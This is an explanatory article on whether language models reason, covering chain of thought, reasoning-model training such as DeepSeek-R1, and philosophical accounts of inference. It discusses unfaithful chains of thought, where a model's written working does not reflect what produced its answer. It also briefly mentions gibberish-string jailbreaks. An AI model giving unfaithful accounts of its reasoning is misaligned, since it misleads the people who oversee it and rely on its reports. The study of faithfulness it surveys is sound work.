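# Do language models reason? Rules of thumb, their limits, and unreliable self-reports

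## How language models produce written reasoning, and what is in dispute

Large language models are computer programs that produce text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since late 2024, many of the leading models have written out long intermediate working before answering a hard question, and this working reads much like a person thinking aloud. Their answers have become very good. In May 2026, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts. Researchers still disagree about whether such answers come from reasoning, retrieval of stored material, or shortcuts that work on most of the problems people set.

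### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given all the tokens so far, it calculates how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of "To be or not to", after which a model might give the highest probability to "be".

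The calculation runs through an artificial neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. The network turns every token into a list of numbers, and each layer updates the lists. In a transformer, the dominant design, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's list. For example, in "The student chose the class because it was easy", the list for "it" gains information about "class". A forward pass is one run through all the layers, from the input to the prediction of one next token.

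Each forward pass yields a single token. The program picks one of the probable tokens, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. A page of output takes hundreds of these runs.

Training sets the network's weights. In pretraining, the longest stage, developers run the network on a very large collection of websites, books and computer code, and after each prediction they adjust the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. This produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, first on questions paired with good responses and then, usually, on responses ranked from better to worse.

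Most companies keep the details of training private, but the Allen Institute for AI published nearly everything about its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then training on a further 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and a final stage to extend the length of text the model can handle. Training the larger of the two reasoning versions took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised chips, with about 47 days spent on these early stages and 9 on everything that followed.

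### The chain of thought

Before anyone trained models specifically to produce written reasoning, researchers found that they could get better answers by changing the prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few solved problems before the one they wanted answered. In one test question, a cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the solved problems showed only final answers. When they also showed the working, the model wrote out its own (23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9) and got the question right. The intermediate steps a model writes before its answer are called a chain of thought.

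The network generates reasoning steps the same way it generates any other tokens. But once it has written "23 − 20 = 3", that text is part of the input to every later forward pass. By the time the model has to produce the final number, its input already contains a 3 and a 6, and it only has to add them. Without the steps, the network has to get from the story to the total in a single pass.

Written steps could matter because a network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can carry out one after another in a single forward pass. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, cite proofs that transformers cannot solve many step-by-step problems in one pass, and that each extra token of working in principle extends what they can compute. The proofs concern what written steps make possible, not whether a particular answer depends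 on the steps above it. Researchers test that dependence by deleting or altering the steps.

### Rewarding right answers

A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained further, usually by reinforcement learning, to use the 2022 technique by default and write a long chain of thought before answering. In reinforcement learning, the model generates text, its attempts are scored, and training makes high-scoring attempts more probable. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for the form relevant here, in which a simple program checks the answer. Earlier practice used a second network to predict how much people would like a response.

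The best-known public account is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its experimental version, R1-Zero, started from a base model and went straight to reinforcement learning. A template told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. For each question the model wrote 16 responses, and a checker gave each a reward for a correct final answer (a number that matched, or a program that passed its tests) and another for keeping to the format. The training procedure then compared each response with its group:

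advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are right. Leaving format aside, each right response earns 1 point and each wrong one earns 0, so the average is 0.25. A right response then has an advantage of about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. The procedure adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the right responses more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable, while limiting how far one update can shift the model. If all 16 are right, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), this is why the Olmo 3 developers removed questions that their model already answered correctly too often.

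Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and began to include passages that rechecked earlier steps or tried a different route. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent. DeepSeek presents this behaviour as emerging from the reward alone, since it gave the model no worked examples at this stage. That may slightly overstate the reward's role. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the leading open experiments of this kind start from models whose pretraining data is undisclosed, so outsiders cannot tell how much similar text was already in that data. They deliberately trained their own model on written-out reasoning well before any reinforcement learning.

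The checker checks only the final answer, and the advantage applies to the whole response. If a chain of thought contains a mistake but still reaches the right answer, training reinforces the mistake along with everything else. Bergmann's IBM explainer, *What is a reasoning model?*, lists this among the known drawbacks of rewarding outcomes.

R1's reasoning resembles a person thinking aloud partly because DeepSeek trained it to. R1-Zero's reasoning mixed English and Chinese in the same passage and was hard to follow. For the version it released as R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of conversational, human-sounding thinking and a reward for staying in one language. It found that the language reward made performance slightly worse.

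OpenAI had released its model, o1, first. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives o1's average score on the same competition as 74%, compared with 12% for the company's earlier model, GPT-4o, and reports that accuracy kept improving as o1 spent longer on each problem.

### Three questions that people run together

Wei and colleagues wrote that a chain of thought imitates the way people reason, but that this left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'". Later discussion has often been less careful, and it tends to treat three separate questions as one.

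One question is whether the process that leads to the answer is reasoning. That depends on what happens in the network and on what a process must have to count as reasoning, which philosophers disagree about. A second question is how far anyone can rely on the process, which depends on which problems it gets right and whether it still does so when they become longer or less familiar. A third is whether the model describes the process accurately. A faithful report of how an answer was reached names what actually produced it, and a chain of thought may or may not be faithful.

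A heating engineer visits a house where the boiler keeps losing pressure. She closes the valves one at a time, checks the gauge after each, and works out that the leak is in the upstairs pipes. When the owner asks how she knew, she says that with this make of boiler the leak is nearly always upstairs. She reasoned well and would probably find the leak in the next house too, but her explanation doesn't describe what she did.

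Suppose the explanation were true, and she had relied on the make and never touched a valve. The owner would have a faithful report of a method that fails when the leak is in the cellar. People could argue at length about whether she had reasoned at all.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that chain of thought improves a language model's accuracy, but that the text isn't necessarily faithful to what goes on inside the model and much of it can be removed without harm. A sensible chain of thought above a correct answer therefore doesn't show that the text is faithful or that all of it was needed. *ReFIne* (2025), a training method for reasoning models, also treats faithfulness and reliability as separate requirements, though it uses reliability in the narrower sense that the model should assess its own steps and accurately estimate how likely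 its answer is to be right.

A further obstacle is that users of commercial models usually don't see the chain of thought itself. When OpenAI launched o1, it chose to show users a summary written by the model and hide the original. It gave several reasons, including competitive advantage. It also said that the hidden text could let the company "read the mind" of the model, if the text is faithful and legible. According to Quanta Magazine, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since adopted the same policy on raw chains of thought.

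### Performance and competence

There is a quick argument that language models cannot reason and a quick argument that they obviously do. Neither works.

Training language models to predict the next token does not rule out that they reason. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that models only predict the next token and therefore do not reason. People who make this argument mistake the target that shaped a system during training for a full description of what the system does. They also overlook the later stages of training, which have other targets. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, yet it has produced eyes that see. Similarly, predicting the next token of a worked solution might require real calculation, but researchers have to study the trained network to find out.

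The quick argument that language models reason is that their answers are right. Cognitive scientists would respond with an old distinction between performance and competence. Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats in an exam performs well without competence, while one who knows the material but panics performs badly despite having it.

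A right answer to the cafeteria question is little evidence of how a model reached it, because three different processes could produce 9. The model's training data could have contained almost the same problem. The model could also have learned a rule of thumb, a procedure that gives right answers over some range of cases with no guarantee outside it. "Subtract whatever follows 'used' and add whatever follows 'bought'" works here, but would fail if the cafeteria had bought the 6 apples for somebody else. Or the model could have a general procedure, one that works the same way whatever the contents or size of the problem. Even working that looks correct leaves some doubt, and wrong working occasionally leads to a right answer. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that ended in correct answers and found two that had reached them by coincidence.

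Wrong answers need the same caution, which Millière and Rathkopf think researchers often neglect when studying machines. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) compared different ways of testing for the same ability. For example, a researcher can ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence, or can directly check which one the model assigns a higher probability. Models often do better on the direct check, and the gap between more and less demanding tests is widest in small models. Those models may track the grammar but have trouble with the request to judge it.

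Comparisons with people can go wrong in the same way. In one case that Millière and Rathkopf describe, people had done better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher gave the models a few examples, they did as well as the people or better. A model may also fail when its chain of thought is limited to a short length and succeed when allowed a longer one, much as a student may fail to do a sum mentally but manage it with pen and paper.

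So test scores are consistent with several accounts of what the models are doing, three of which dominate the debate. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, holds that models perform what he calls "approximate retrieval", producing answers by association with examples in their training data, and that the chain of thought mainly helps with this retrieval. Others hold that models apply large collections of rules of thumb without checking whether the rules work for the problem at hand. A third group, which includes Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, holds that current models reason in the full sense. Bubeck said that the system behind the unit distance proof "is reasoning like a human would".

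## What a process must have to count as reasoning

Bubeck and Kambhampati could agree on everything that happens inside a language model and still disagree about whether it reasons, because "reasoning" has no settled meaning. Philosophers have long argued about what makes a change of belief count as reasoning, mostly with people in mind. The accounts below range from the strictest, under which no machine reasons, to the loosest, under which a hunting lion does.

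Most of these accounts are about inference, meaning a step from things one already believes to a new belief. (Engineers also use "inference" to mean running a trained model.) The stock example comes from the philosopher Paul Boghossian. A man wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so he concludes that the streets are wet. Logicians call this form of inference modus ponens, which goes from "p" and "if p, then q" to "q". Philosophers disagree about what makes the man's step an inference, though they agree that it is one.

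### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Reasoning requires more than one belief causing another. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) borrows an example from Alvin Plantinga in which a man sees Aline, drops his coffee at the sight of her, and comes to believe that his shirt is stained. His belief that he sees Aline helped cause his belief about the shirt, but he didn't infer one from the other. Requiring a more direct cause doesn't help. Boghossian imagines a depressed man who, whenever he thinks he is having fun, immediately thinks that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought directly causes the second, but the man doesn't infer the second from the first.

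According to Boghossian, the depressive isn't inferring, because he doesn't regard his fun as a reason to believe in the suffering. Boghossian's taking condition therefore requires a thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion, and to draw the conclusion because of that. He sees inferring as something the whole person does to find out what follows from what they believe.

The condition explains some puzzling facts. A mathematician will be upset to learn that her premises only make her conclusion likely, while a scientist may not mind, because the two took their premises to give different kinds of support. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the axioms of arithmetic, but almost nobody can infer it directly from them, because without the proof they can't see that it follows.

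If "taking" is a belief that the conclusion follows, it can lead to a regress, a problem that goes back to Lewis Carroll. Valaris's *Reasoning and Regress* illustrates it with a woman called Mary, who knows that a snake is an asp viper and that if it is an asp viper, it is venomous. She concludes that it is venomous. If she also needs to believe that this conclusion follows, and that belief works as another premise, she is reasoning from three premises. But whatever made the extra belief necessary with two premises makes another one necessary with three. She then needs a fourth premise, a fifth, and so on, and never reaches the conclusion.

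Boghossian found a similar regress when he tried to explain taking as following a rule. Someone with a policy of answering every email immediately has to understand the policy, notice that an email has come, and conclude that it needs an answer now. That last step is itself an inference. If every inference means following a rule, and following a rule always takes an inference, nobody can begin to infer anything. According to Valaris's *What Reasoning Might Be*, Boghossian responded by accepting rule-following as a basic mental capacity that can't be analyzed further.

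Boghossian later became more hopeful. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018), he holds that in basic cases people take premises to support a conclusion because they have a vivid impression that it must be true if the premises are. They don't infer that impression, so no regress starts there. To explain how the impression leads to the conclusion without a further inference, he compares it to a tennis player's intention to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. The intention is general, but the player doesn't have to reason from it to each stroke. In quick everyday inferences, where people notice no such state, Boghossian says it guides them tacitly, as the rules for operating a phone do after some practice.

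The tennis player example makes it plausible that the regress stops somewhere, but it doesn't show what stops it. One candidate is a mechanism that simply produces the conclusion, without any taking. Wright (2012), commenting on Boghossian's original paper, concluded that philosophers should drop the taking condition. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, also rejects it, arguing that it can't plausibly explain all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inference. Valaris keeps a version of the condition. On his view, believing that the premises support the conclusion is part of what it is to believe the conclusion by reasoning, rather than a further cause of that belief.

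For a language model to satisfy Boghossian's condition, something in the model would have to represent the premises as supporting the conclusion, and this representation would have to help produce the conclusion. The model would also need beliefs, and whether models have them is a separate dispute. Writing "therefore" is not enough. Boghossian rejects the suggestion that a person's reasons are whatever they would cite if asked. Citing a reason may be very good evidence that it was the reason, but it can't make it so, because a reason must have had an effect at the time. The same applies to a model that explains its answer when a user asks.

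Boghossian excludes machines in a single sentence of the 2018 paper. He writes that people don't hold machines responsible for their reasoning, and at best hold the designers, builders or users responsible. The argument rests on the idea that inferring is an action the thinker controls and could have done differently. He applies it to all machines, but it relies on how people treat machines now and includes no test of control that a machine would fail.

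### Rules built into the system

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, start from psychology and leave responsibility aside. They describe someone so absorbed in reading Descartes that she doesn't consciously notice her front door opening. A moment later she finds herself believing that her roommate is home. The person who comes in is usually the landlord, so a mere association would have brought the landlord to mind. But the landlord is abroad, and her mind seems to have used that fact without her attending to it.

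Inference of this kind has experimental support. In a study by Reverberi and colleagues that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite, people saw a sentence of the form "if p, then q" for 2.5 seconds. Then "p" appeared for 50 milliseconds, too briefly for them to notice, and primed them for "q". When "q" appeared instead, it did not prime them for "p", although the sentence had mentioned both. An association between the two should have primed people in both directions.

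Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call the basic kind of inference a bare inferential transition. A move from mental state A to mental state B is one if it meets three conditions:

1. A and B are discursive, which means that they are made of parts in the way a sentence is. "Bananas are often yellow" divides into words, and cutting it elsewhere gives nonsense. A picture of a banana has no such divisions, and any piece of it still shows some of the banana.
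2. The system has a built-in rule of the form "if a state has this structure, produce a state with that structure", and A and B fit the two halves of the rule because of how their parts are arranged.
3. No intervening factor is responsible for the move.

In the rain example, A consists of the thoughts "it rained" and "if it rained, the streets are wet". They have the structure "p" and "if p, then q", and the built-in rule is to produce "q", which here is "the streets are wet". The same rule would apply to thoughts about Socrates and mortality, or to thoughts containing technical terms in physics that the thinker barely understands. The third condition excludes somebody who has both thoughts and then thinks of wet streets only because rain always reminds him of them. His thoughts happen to fit modus ponens, but the rule didn't produce the last one.

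A built-in rule is a fact about how the system would go from state to state if nothing interfered, so it is hard to infer from behaviour. Carroll's regress never starts, because the rule is not a belief or an instruction that the system looks up. According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, a mind can have a rule and seldom conform to it, because memory fails or something else goes wrong, and it can also conform to a rule it doesn't have. Their account also allows for a kind of taking, in which the thinker would endorse the transition. A logician who rejects modus ponens may still make the transition, since her mind works that way, but she would not endorse it. Most people would endorse it, and their transitions are what the paper calls rich inferential transitions.

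Valaris's objection to these accounts is that rules of form are about thoughts, while a person reasoning about Socrates is thinking about Socrates. The objection is strongest if the reasoner has to consult the rule. It is weaker against Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, which doesn't require the reasoner to represent the rule at all.

To make bare inferential transitions, a language model would need internal states with sentence-like parts, and a mechanism that applies a rule to the arrangement of those parts, whatever they are about. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say this rule belongs to the "architecture", but engineers use that word for a network's layout before training. In a language model, the rule would have to be in the trained weights.

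Researchers would have to intervene in the network to find it there. Millière and Buckner describe how this works for grammar. Finding information about singular and plural in a model's internal states shows only that the information is present. When researchers erased it, the model got worse at matching verbs to subjects, so it had been using the information. A comparable test for modus ponens would replace one proposition with another inside the network and check whether the same mechanism produces the matching conclusion. Some researchers report circuits that apply general procedures of roughly this sort.

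The requirement of sentence-like parts is the most doubtful of the three. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum acknowledge that some researchers deny that even human thoughts have such parts, but defend the assumption because it explains so much. If a network turned out to follow modus ponens without them, one could reasonably conclude that the definition is wrong.

### Steps that depend on the subject matter

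Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also describe a system with a built-in routine that goes from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet". The routine follows a rule, and it needn't be an association, since experience with dry streets might never undo it. They still don't count it as inference, because the rule is specific to rain and streets.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea describes this as the difference between content-specific and non-content-specific computation. In a content-specific computation, such as the routine about rain, the steps give right results because of what the particular states represent. In a non-content-specific computation, such as modus ponens, the steps would be just as sound with any other contents in the same form.

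Content-specific steps are easy to undervalue. A doctor who goes straight from a rash to the right diagnosis may be making one, and she may be very good at it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum count even the step from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured" as inference only if the thinker also uses the thought that red things are coloured. Otherwise, they say, it is an association that perhaps developed from earlier inferences and still feels like inference.

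A content-specific routine has no protection against a change of subject or circumstance. The routine about rain goes wrong in a covered arcade. It is a rule of thumb, like the one in the cafeteria example, and nothing in it shows where it stops being valid.

A language model that computes in the non-content-specific way would have to apply the same steps to contents that are new to it. "If the vonts are mirrid, then the sprell is open" should be no harder for it to reason from than the sentence about rain. A model could pass this test for short logical arguments and fail it for multiplication, so Shea's distinction is better applied to one kind of problem at a time than to a model as a whole. Passing the test also doesn't show that the model's answers are right, since a general procedure can still be wrong.

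### The lioness and the giraffe

Cameron Buckner's minimum standard for inference is much less demanding than logic. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) summarises his 2019 account, which starts with lions in the Selous Game Reserve. Lions seldom hunt giraffes because giraffes can kick, but these lions have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed can't. A lioness who sees one there judges that the scene resembles earlier safe ones and attacks, though she would leave the same giraffe alone on open ground.

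Buckner counts this as inference, even though she has no language and applies no formal rule. She categorizes the situation by its similarity to past experience, and what she does depends on how it looks to her. Buckner considers inference a refined form of association, so he rejects the sharp line that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum draw between the two. His account strictly covers only choosing what to do, but he assumes, as do Gottlieb and colleagues, that a similar account holds for forming beliefs.

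The standard is low, but some behaviour does not meet it. Boghossian repeats a contrast from another philosopher, Hilary Kornblith. A frog will keep snapping up lead pellets that someone rolls past it. A piping plover feigns a broken wing to lure predators from its nest, but stops for a particular animal that has proved harmless. Kornblith concludes that the plover reasons. Boghossian answers with his example of the depressive, whose thoughts also depend on their content. His reply seems less damaging to Buckner than to Kornblith, since the lioness changes her judgment with the circumstances, while the depressive thinks of suffering every time.

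A language model would meet Buckner's bound if it sorted new cases by their similarity to what it had learned, and responded differently when the context changed what a familiar cue meant. This is probably the easiest account for a trained network to satisfy. A suitable test keeps a problem looking the same but changes the one circumstance that matters. For example, if the cafeteria buys 6 apples for somebody else and the model still adds them, it is responding to a familiar cue without regard to context, as the frog does.

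### Answering for what one has said

Robert Brandom's account concerns what a speaker owes other people after speaking, so it doesn't fit on the same scale. *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* (Muhammad, 2026) applies it to a language model. For Brandom, someone who gives a reason undertakes commitments. She can lose her entitlement to them if they prove incompatible with something else, and then she has to repair or withdraw what she said. For example, if she says that a bridge is safe because engineers inspected it last month, and then learns that they inspected a different bridge, she has to find another reason or stop saying that it is safe.

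Muhammad examined one short answer from Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. He treated the answer as a set of commitments and tested them by moving the discussion into more morally loaded vocabulary and by stipulating a research finding that conflicted with one of its optimistic premises. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its view, but in his judgment it did not clearly take responsibility for withdrawing commitments. He concludes that such explanations are tools for people who exchange reasons, and that the models are not yet unambiguously participants in that exchange. One answer from one model can't support a much stronger conclusion, and another reader might judge the withdrawals differently.

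To meet Brandom's standard, a model would have to keep track of what it has claimed and give up a claim when it no longer has support. A model can easily apologize for a mistake, so a researcher should check what it goes on to claim. If it says it withdraws the premise about the inspection but still relies on the bridge being safe three paragraphs later, it hasn't actually withdrawn the premise. Commitments also have to last. A model may well repeat a claim it retracted in an earlier conversation, although a person would still be bound by the retraction the next day.

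### Why a bad inference is still an inference

Someone who has to withdraw a bad reason still gave a reason. Some arguments about language models depend on denying this. Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argue that language models don't think, because if they did, they would be both rational and not rational. To support the claim that they would be rational, Stoljar and Zhang say that if a creature never responded correctly to its evidence, it would be better to assume that it wasn't a thinker at all.

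Gottlieb and colleagues reply that being irrational means making incorrect inferences, so anyone who is irrational still makes inferences. A maths teacher who finds a faulty step in a pupil's proof would still say the pupil had made an inference.

Bad reasoning still counts as reasoning on three quite different accounts. On Boghossian's, a person can take a premise to support a conclusion when it doesn't, much as a person who sees a straight stick as bent is still seeing the stick. Boghossian altered a definition of Gottlob Frege's because its wording implied that nobody could reason badly. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, the built-in rule may itself be a bad one. "If it rained, the streets are wet; the streets are wet; so it rained" follows a rule that works the same way with any contents, but the conclusion is false if a street-cleaning lorry wet the streets instead. On the third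 account, the lioness can also make a mistake. An overnight storm might leave a layer of sand slightly too thin to hold a giraffe's legs. If she can't see the difference, she makes the same kind of judgment as before and may get kicked.

A wrong answer does not show that a model failed to reason. Stoljar and Zhang are correct that if a system never got anything right, an observer would have little reason to credit it with inferences. They put language models in that class because, they argue, the models' premises would only ever be about patterns of tokens, and such premises don't support conclusions about the world. That is a claim about what the models' internal states represent, and mistakes in the models' answers are not evidence for it.

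Mistakes are more useful than correct answers for identifying the process a model used. If a model concludes that it rained whenever the streets are wet, and makes the same error with snakes and with invented words, it probably has a general but invalid rule. Errors that appear only with unfamiliar content suggest a content-specific routine.

### Which system would be the reasoner

All of these accounts refer to a thinker or a system, which for a language model could be at least two things. One is the network during a single forward pass. Another is the network together with the text it writes and rereads over hundreds of passes.

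A single pass is too short for a long derivation, though it might be enough for one application of modus ponens. Even then, the model may not have inferred anything. Gottlieb and colleagues point out that seeing involves inference, because the early visual system must work out from ambiguous signals what is in front of the eyes. Yet nobody thinks a person looking at a chair performs those inferences herself. Boghossian's account excludes such processes in people and would exclude their counterparts in a network. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum leave open whether the thinker or only a subsystem follows a built-in rule.

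The case for including the text draws on what people do with pen and paper. Munroe (2023), in *What's So Special About Reasoning?*, argues that things outside the head can be part of the process by which a person updates a belief. His main example is the abacus. Some people learn to calculate by picturing an abacus and moving the imagined beads until they reach the answer. Each position and move of the imagined abacus matches one on a real abacus. Munroe argues that if the imagined beads help to establish the person's reasons for the answer, so do the real ones. He reserves the word "reasoning" for the mental part, and in his examples a person always moves the beads.

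In one respect the argument is easier to make for a language model, because without the text that links one pass to the next, there is no extended process to evaluate. But the beads matter in Munroe's example because the user calculates with them. Someone who moves the beads while doing the sum in their head isn't calculating with the abacus. Similarly, a model's written steps belong to the process only if its answer depends on them.

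The choice also affects which conditions a model can meet. Written sentences have parts, so the network and its text together meet the demand for discursive states, whatever the network's internal states are like. The rule that leads from one sentence to the next would still have to be in the network. If a model writes "this follows from the two facts above" before it concludes, researchers can alter that sentence and see whether the conclusion changes, which is much simpler than looking for the same judgment inside a single pass. Only something that lasts through a conversation could withdraw a claim in Brandom's sense. For a problem that takes many steps, the network with its text is therefore the better candidate, and the single pass is where to look for the individual steps.

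| Account | What would have to be true of a language model | Kind of evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Taking condition (Boghossian) | Something in it represents the premises as supporting the conclusion and helps to produce the conclusion; the step is under its control | Interventions that remove or reverse that state and change the conclusion; some test of control, which nobody has specified |
| Bare inferential transitions (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum) | It has states with sentence-like parts, and a rule in its trained weights that works on their arrangement | Interventions inside the network that swap the contents and keep the form |
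| Non-content-specific computation (Shea) | The same steps work for any contents in the same form | Problems with unfamiliar or invented contents, together with study of the network's internal steps |
| Lower bound for inference (Buckner) | It sorts new cases by similarity to what it has learned, and adjusts to context | Familiar problems with one decisive circumstance changed |
| Commitments (Brandom) | It keeps track of its claims and gives up those it can no longer support | Challenges in conversation, followed by a check that dependent claims go too and stay gone |

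## The view that models retrieve and associate but do not reason

People who deny that language models reason usually accept that the models get hard questions right, but they disagree with Bubeck about how the models do it. Kambhampati thinks the models draw on a loose sort of memory. Some philosophers think that if models have minds at all, those minds only associate one thing with another.

### Approximate retrieval

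A language model rebuilds text word by word from probabilities, whereas a database returns a stored record exactly. The model may therefore mix pieces of several sources, and it has trouble reproducing any one of them in full. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, calls this approximate retrieval. In his view, it explains both why models seem creative and why they make things up.

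Kambhampati's evidence came from planning problems, which ask for a sequence of permitted actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. In Blocks World, a standard example, the actions move blocks and the goal is a particular arrangement of stacks. In 2023 GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, solved about 30% of these problems, more than its predecessors. To test whether it was planning or recalling similar plans, Kambhampati's group disguised the names of the actions and objects. GPT-4's accuracy fell steeply, even though the structure of the problems stayed the same and ordinary planning software still solved them easily.

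That result concerns a model from 2023 and can't settle what current models do. But it shows what the hypothesis predicts. Disguising the surface of a problem should make a system that retrieves do worse, but should make little difference to one that plans.

Kambhampati compares the problem of telling reasoning from retrieval to a job interview. The first time an interviewer asked why manhole covers are round, the answer may have shown how well the candidate could analyse a question. Now it mostly shows whether the candidate prepared. A model's correct answer is hard to interpret for the same reason, because training on much of the web has exposed the model to nearly everything it might be asked.

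He also sets a demanding standard for reasoning. Finding a shortcut counts only if the solver can show from first principles that it is correct. That would exclude Buckner's lioness and much of what people do every day. He told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that approximate retrieval falls between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching.

Models can't always be retrieving finished answers. Nobody had solved the unit distance problem, so OpenAI's model had no solution to recall. According to Kambhampati, a reasoning model has absorbed a huge number of written examples of reasoning and combines them into a plausible result.

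### What the written tokens are for

On this view, the chain of thought can't record the model's reasoning, because the model doesn't reason. Kambhampati thinks the tokens become part of the model's input and make a useful continuation more likely. He compares this to people mumbling to themselves to jog their memory. Related words may help, but it hardly matters which ones.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, express the idea as prompt augmentation. Let T be a task and A some extra text. The extra text is useful if

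P(the model solves T, given T + A) > P(the model solves T, given T alone)

Training a reasoning model then amounts to teaching it to supply a useful A for each T. The inequality does not require A to make sense to a reader. Kambhampati and colleagues note that some jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, work by adding strings of gibberish. They also cite their own experiments, in which small models still did well after being trained on intermediate steps from other problems.

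But the inequality also holds for ordinary calculation. In the cafeteria problem, writing "23 − 20 = 3" makes the right answer more likely because the answer depends on that 3. The inequality therefore covers both a cue that prompts recall and a step that computes part of the answer. Kambhampati and colleagues describe the proposal as speculative.

They are more confident in dismissing the "aha moment" that DeepSeek reported in R1's chains of thought. A person who says "aha" has often just realised something. They argue that a model has no internal state that could change in this way, because the next forward pass differs only in having one more token to read. This argument seems too quick, since something in the network made "aha" a likely next token, and attention lets later passes use what the network computed at earlier tokens. Whether those computations include anything like noticing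 a mistake depends on the network.

Another of Kambhampati's reasons for doubt is that, given how developers train these models, describing their reasoning step by step is a much harder task than guessing the answer. That may be true, but a model could carry out the steps in the text without describing anything, and for a long problem this may be easier than guessing in a single forward pass.

### Checkable subjects and the inference horizon

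Reasoning models have improved steadily at mathematics and programming, as one would expect if they do approximate retrieval. In both subjects, unlike in essay writing, a program can often check the answer during reinforcement learning. Kambhampati and colleagues describe this training as compiling the checker's signal into the model's weights, so that its guesses come to resemble guesses that pass. The model needs enough examples of successful steps to put together something the checker will accept, but it doesn't have to learn a general procedure.

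But other views lead to the same expectation. People also learn faster when somebody marks their exercises, so progress in checkable subjects isn't evidence for retrieval over reasoning.

The inference horizon is how far a model's training lets it follow a series of steps. Kambhampati believes that researchers at Apple exposed this limit in 2025, when reasoning models failed completely on certain puzzles. Bubeck blames those failures on a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. Newer models do seem to follow steps further, though unevenly. Kambhampati suspects that they improved through more examples and cleverer rewards, and that in most cases they still haven't learned the algorithm.

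A person who knows long multiplication will make more mistakes with longer numbers and may run out of paper, but the method works for numbers of any length. An inference horizon would instead fall where the training examples end. To distinguish these two kinds of limit, researchers could train otherwise identical models on problems of different lengths and check whether the models trained on longer problems start to fail at greater lengths.

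A model can fail on an easy problem if it differs from the problems in its training data. Kambhampati and colleagues trained a small transformer on complicated mazes and then gave it a grid with no walls between start and finish. It failed, and often wrote extremely long working until it reached its length limit. An empty grid is about the easiest maze possible, but the training data contained none. It is hard to judge how far this result applies to large models with far more varied training.

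### The appearance of explanation

In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) examine abduction, reasoning from an observation to something that would explain it. For example, someone comes home to a wet lawn and supposes that it rained. In inference to the best explanation, the person also considers other explanations, such as a sprinkler, and accepts the one that best explains all the evidence.

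Floridi and colleagues agree that language models write text of exactly this form. They imagine a user asking why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model suggests a weak battery or thick engine oil, then says that, based on the user's description, the battery is most likely. A mechanic might say the same after weighing the evidence. According to Floridi and colleagues, the model adds this conclusion because people tend to end explanations that way. The user mentioned only the cold, so the conclusion refers to evidence nobody gave. Floridi and colleagues made up the exchange, so it illustrates their claim but doesn't support it.

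Their main point is that scientists put forward hypotheses and then test them, while a language model on its own only puts them forward. It goes from "smoke" to "fire" because texts link the words as effect and cause, whereas a person infers that something is actually burning. One consequence, which they call over-abduction, is that the model tends to offer an explanation when a careful person would say that more information is needed.

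Researchers can measure over-abduction, but other parts of the argument are harder to test. Floridi and colleagues respond to the objection that models sometimes beat people on reasoning tests by saying that the models have probably seen many similar problems and would fail if the format changed. They also say that better models produce explanations that are harder to distinguish from human ones, which they count as better imitation. It isn't clear what result could count against their view if they treat failures as evidence that models don't reason and successes as good imitation.

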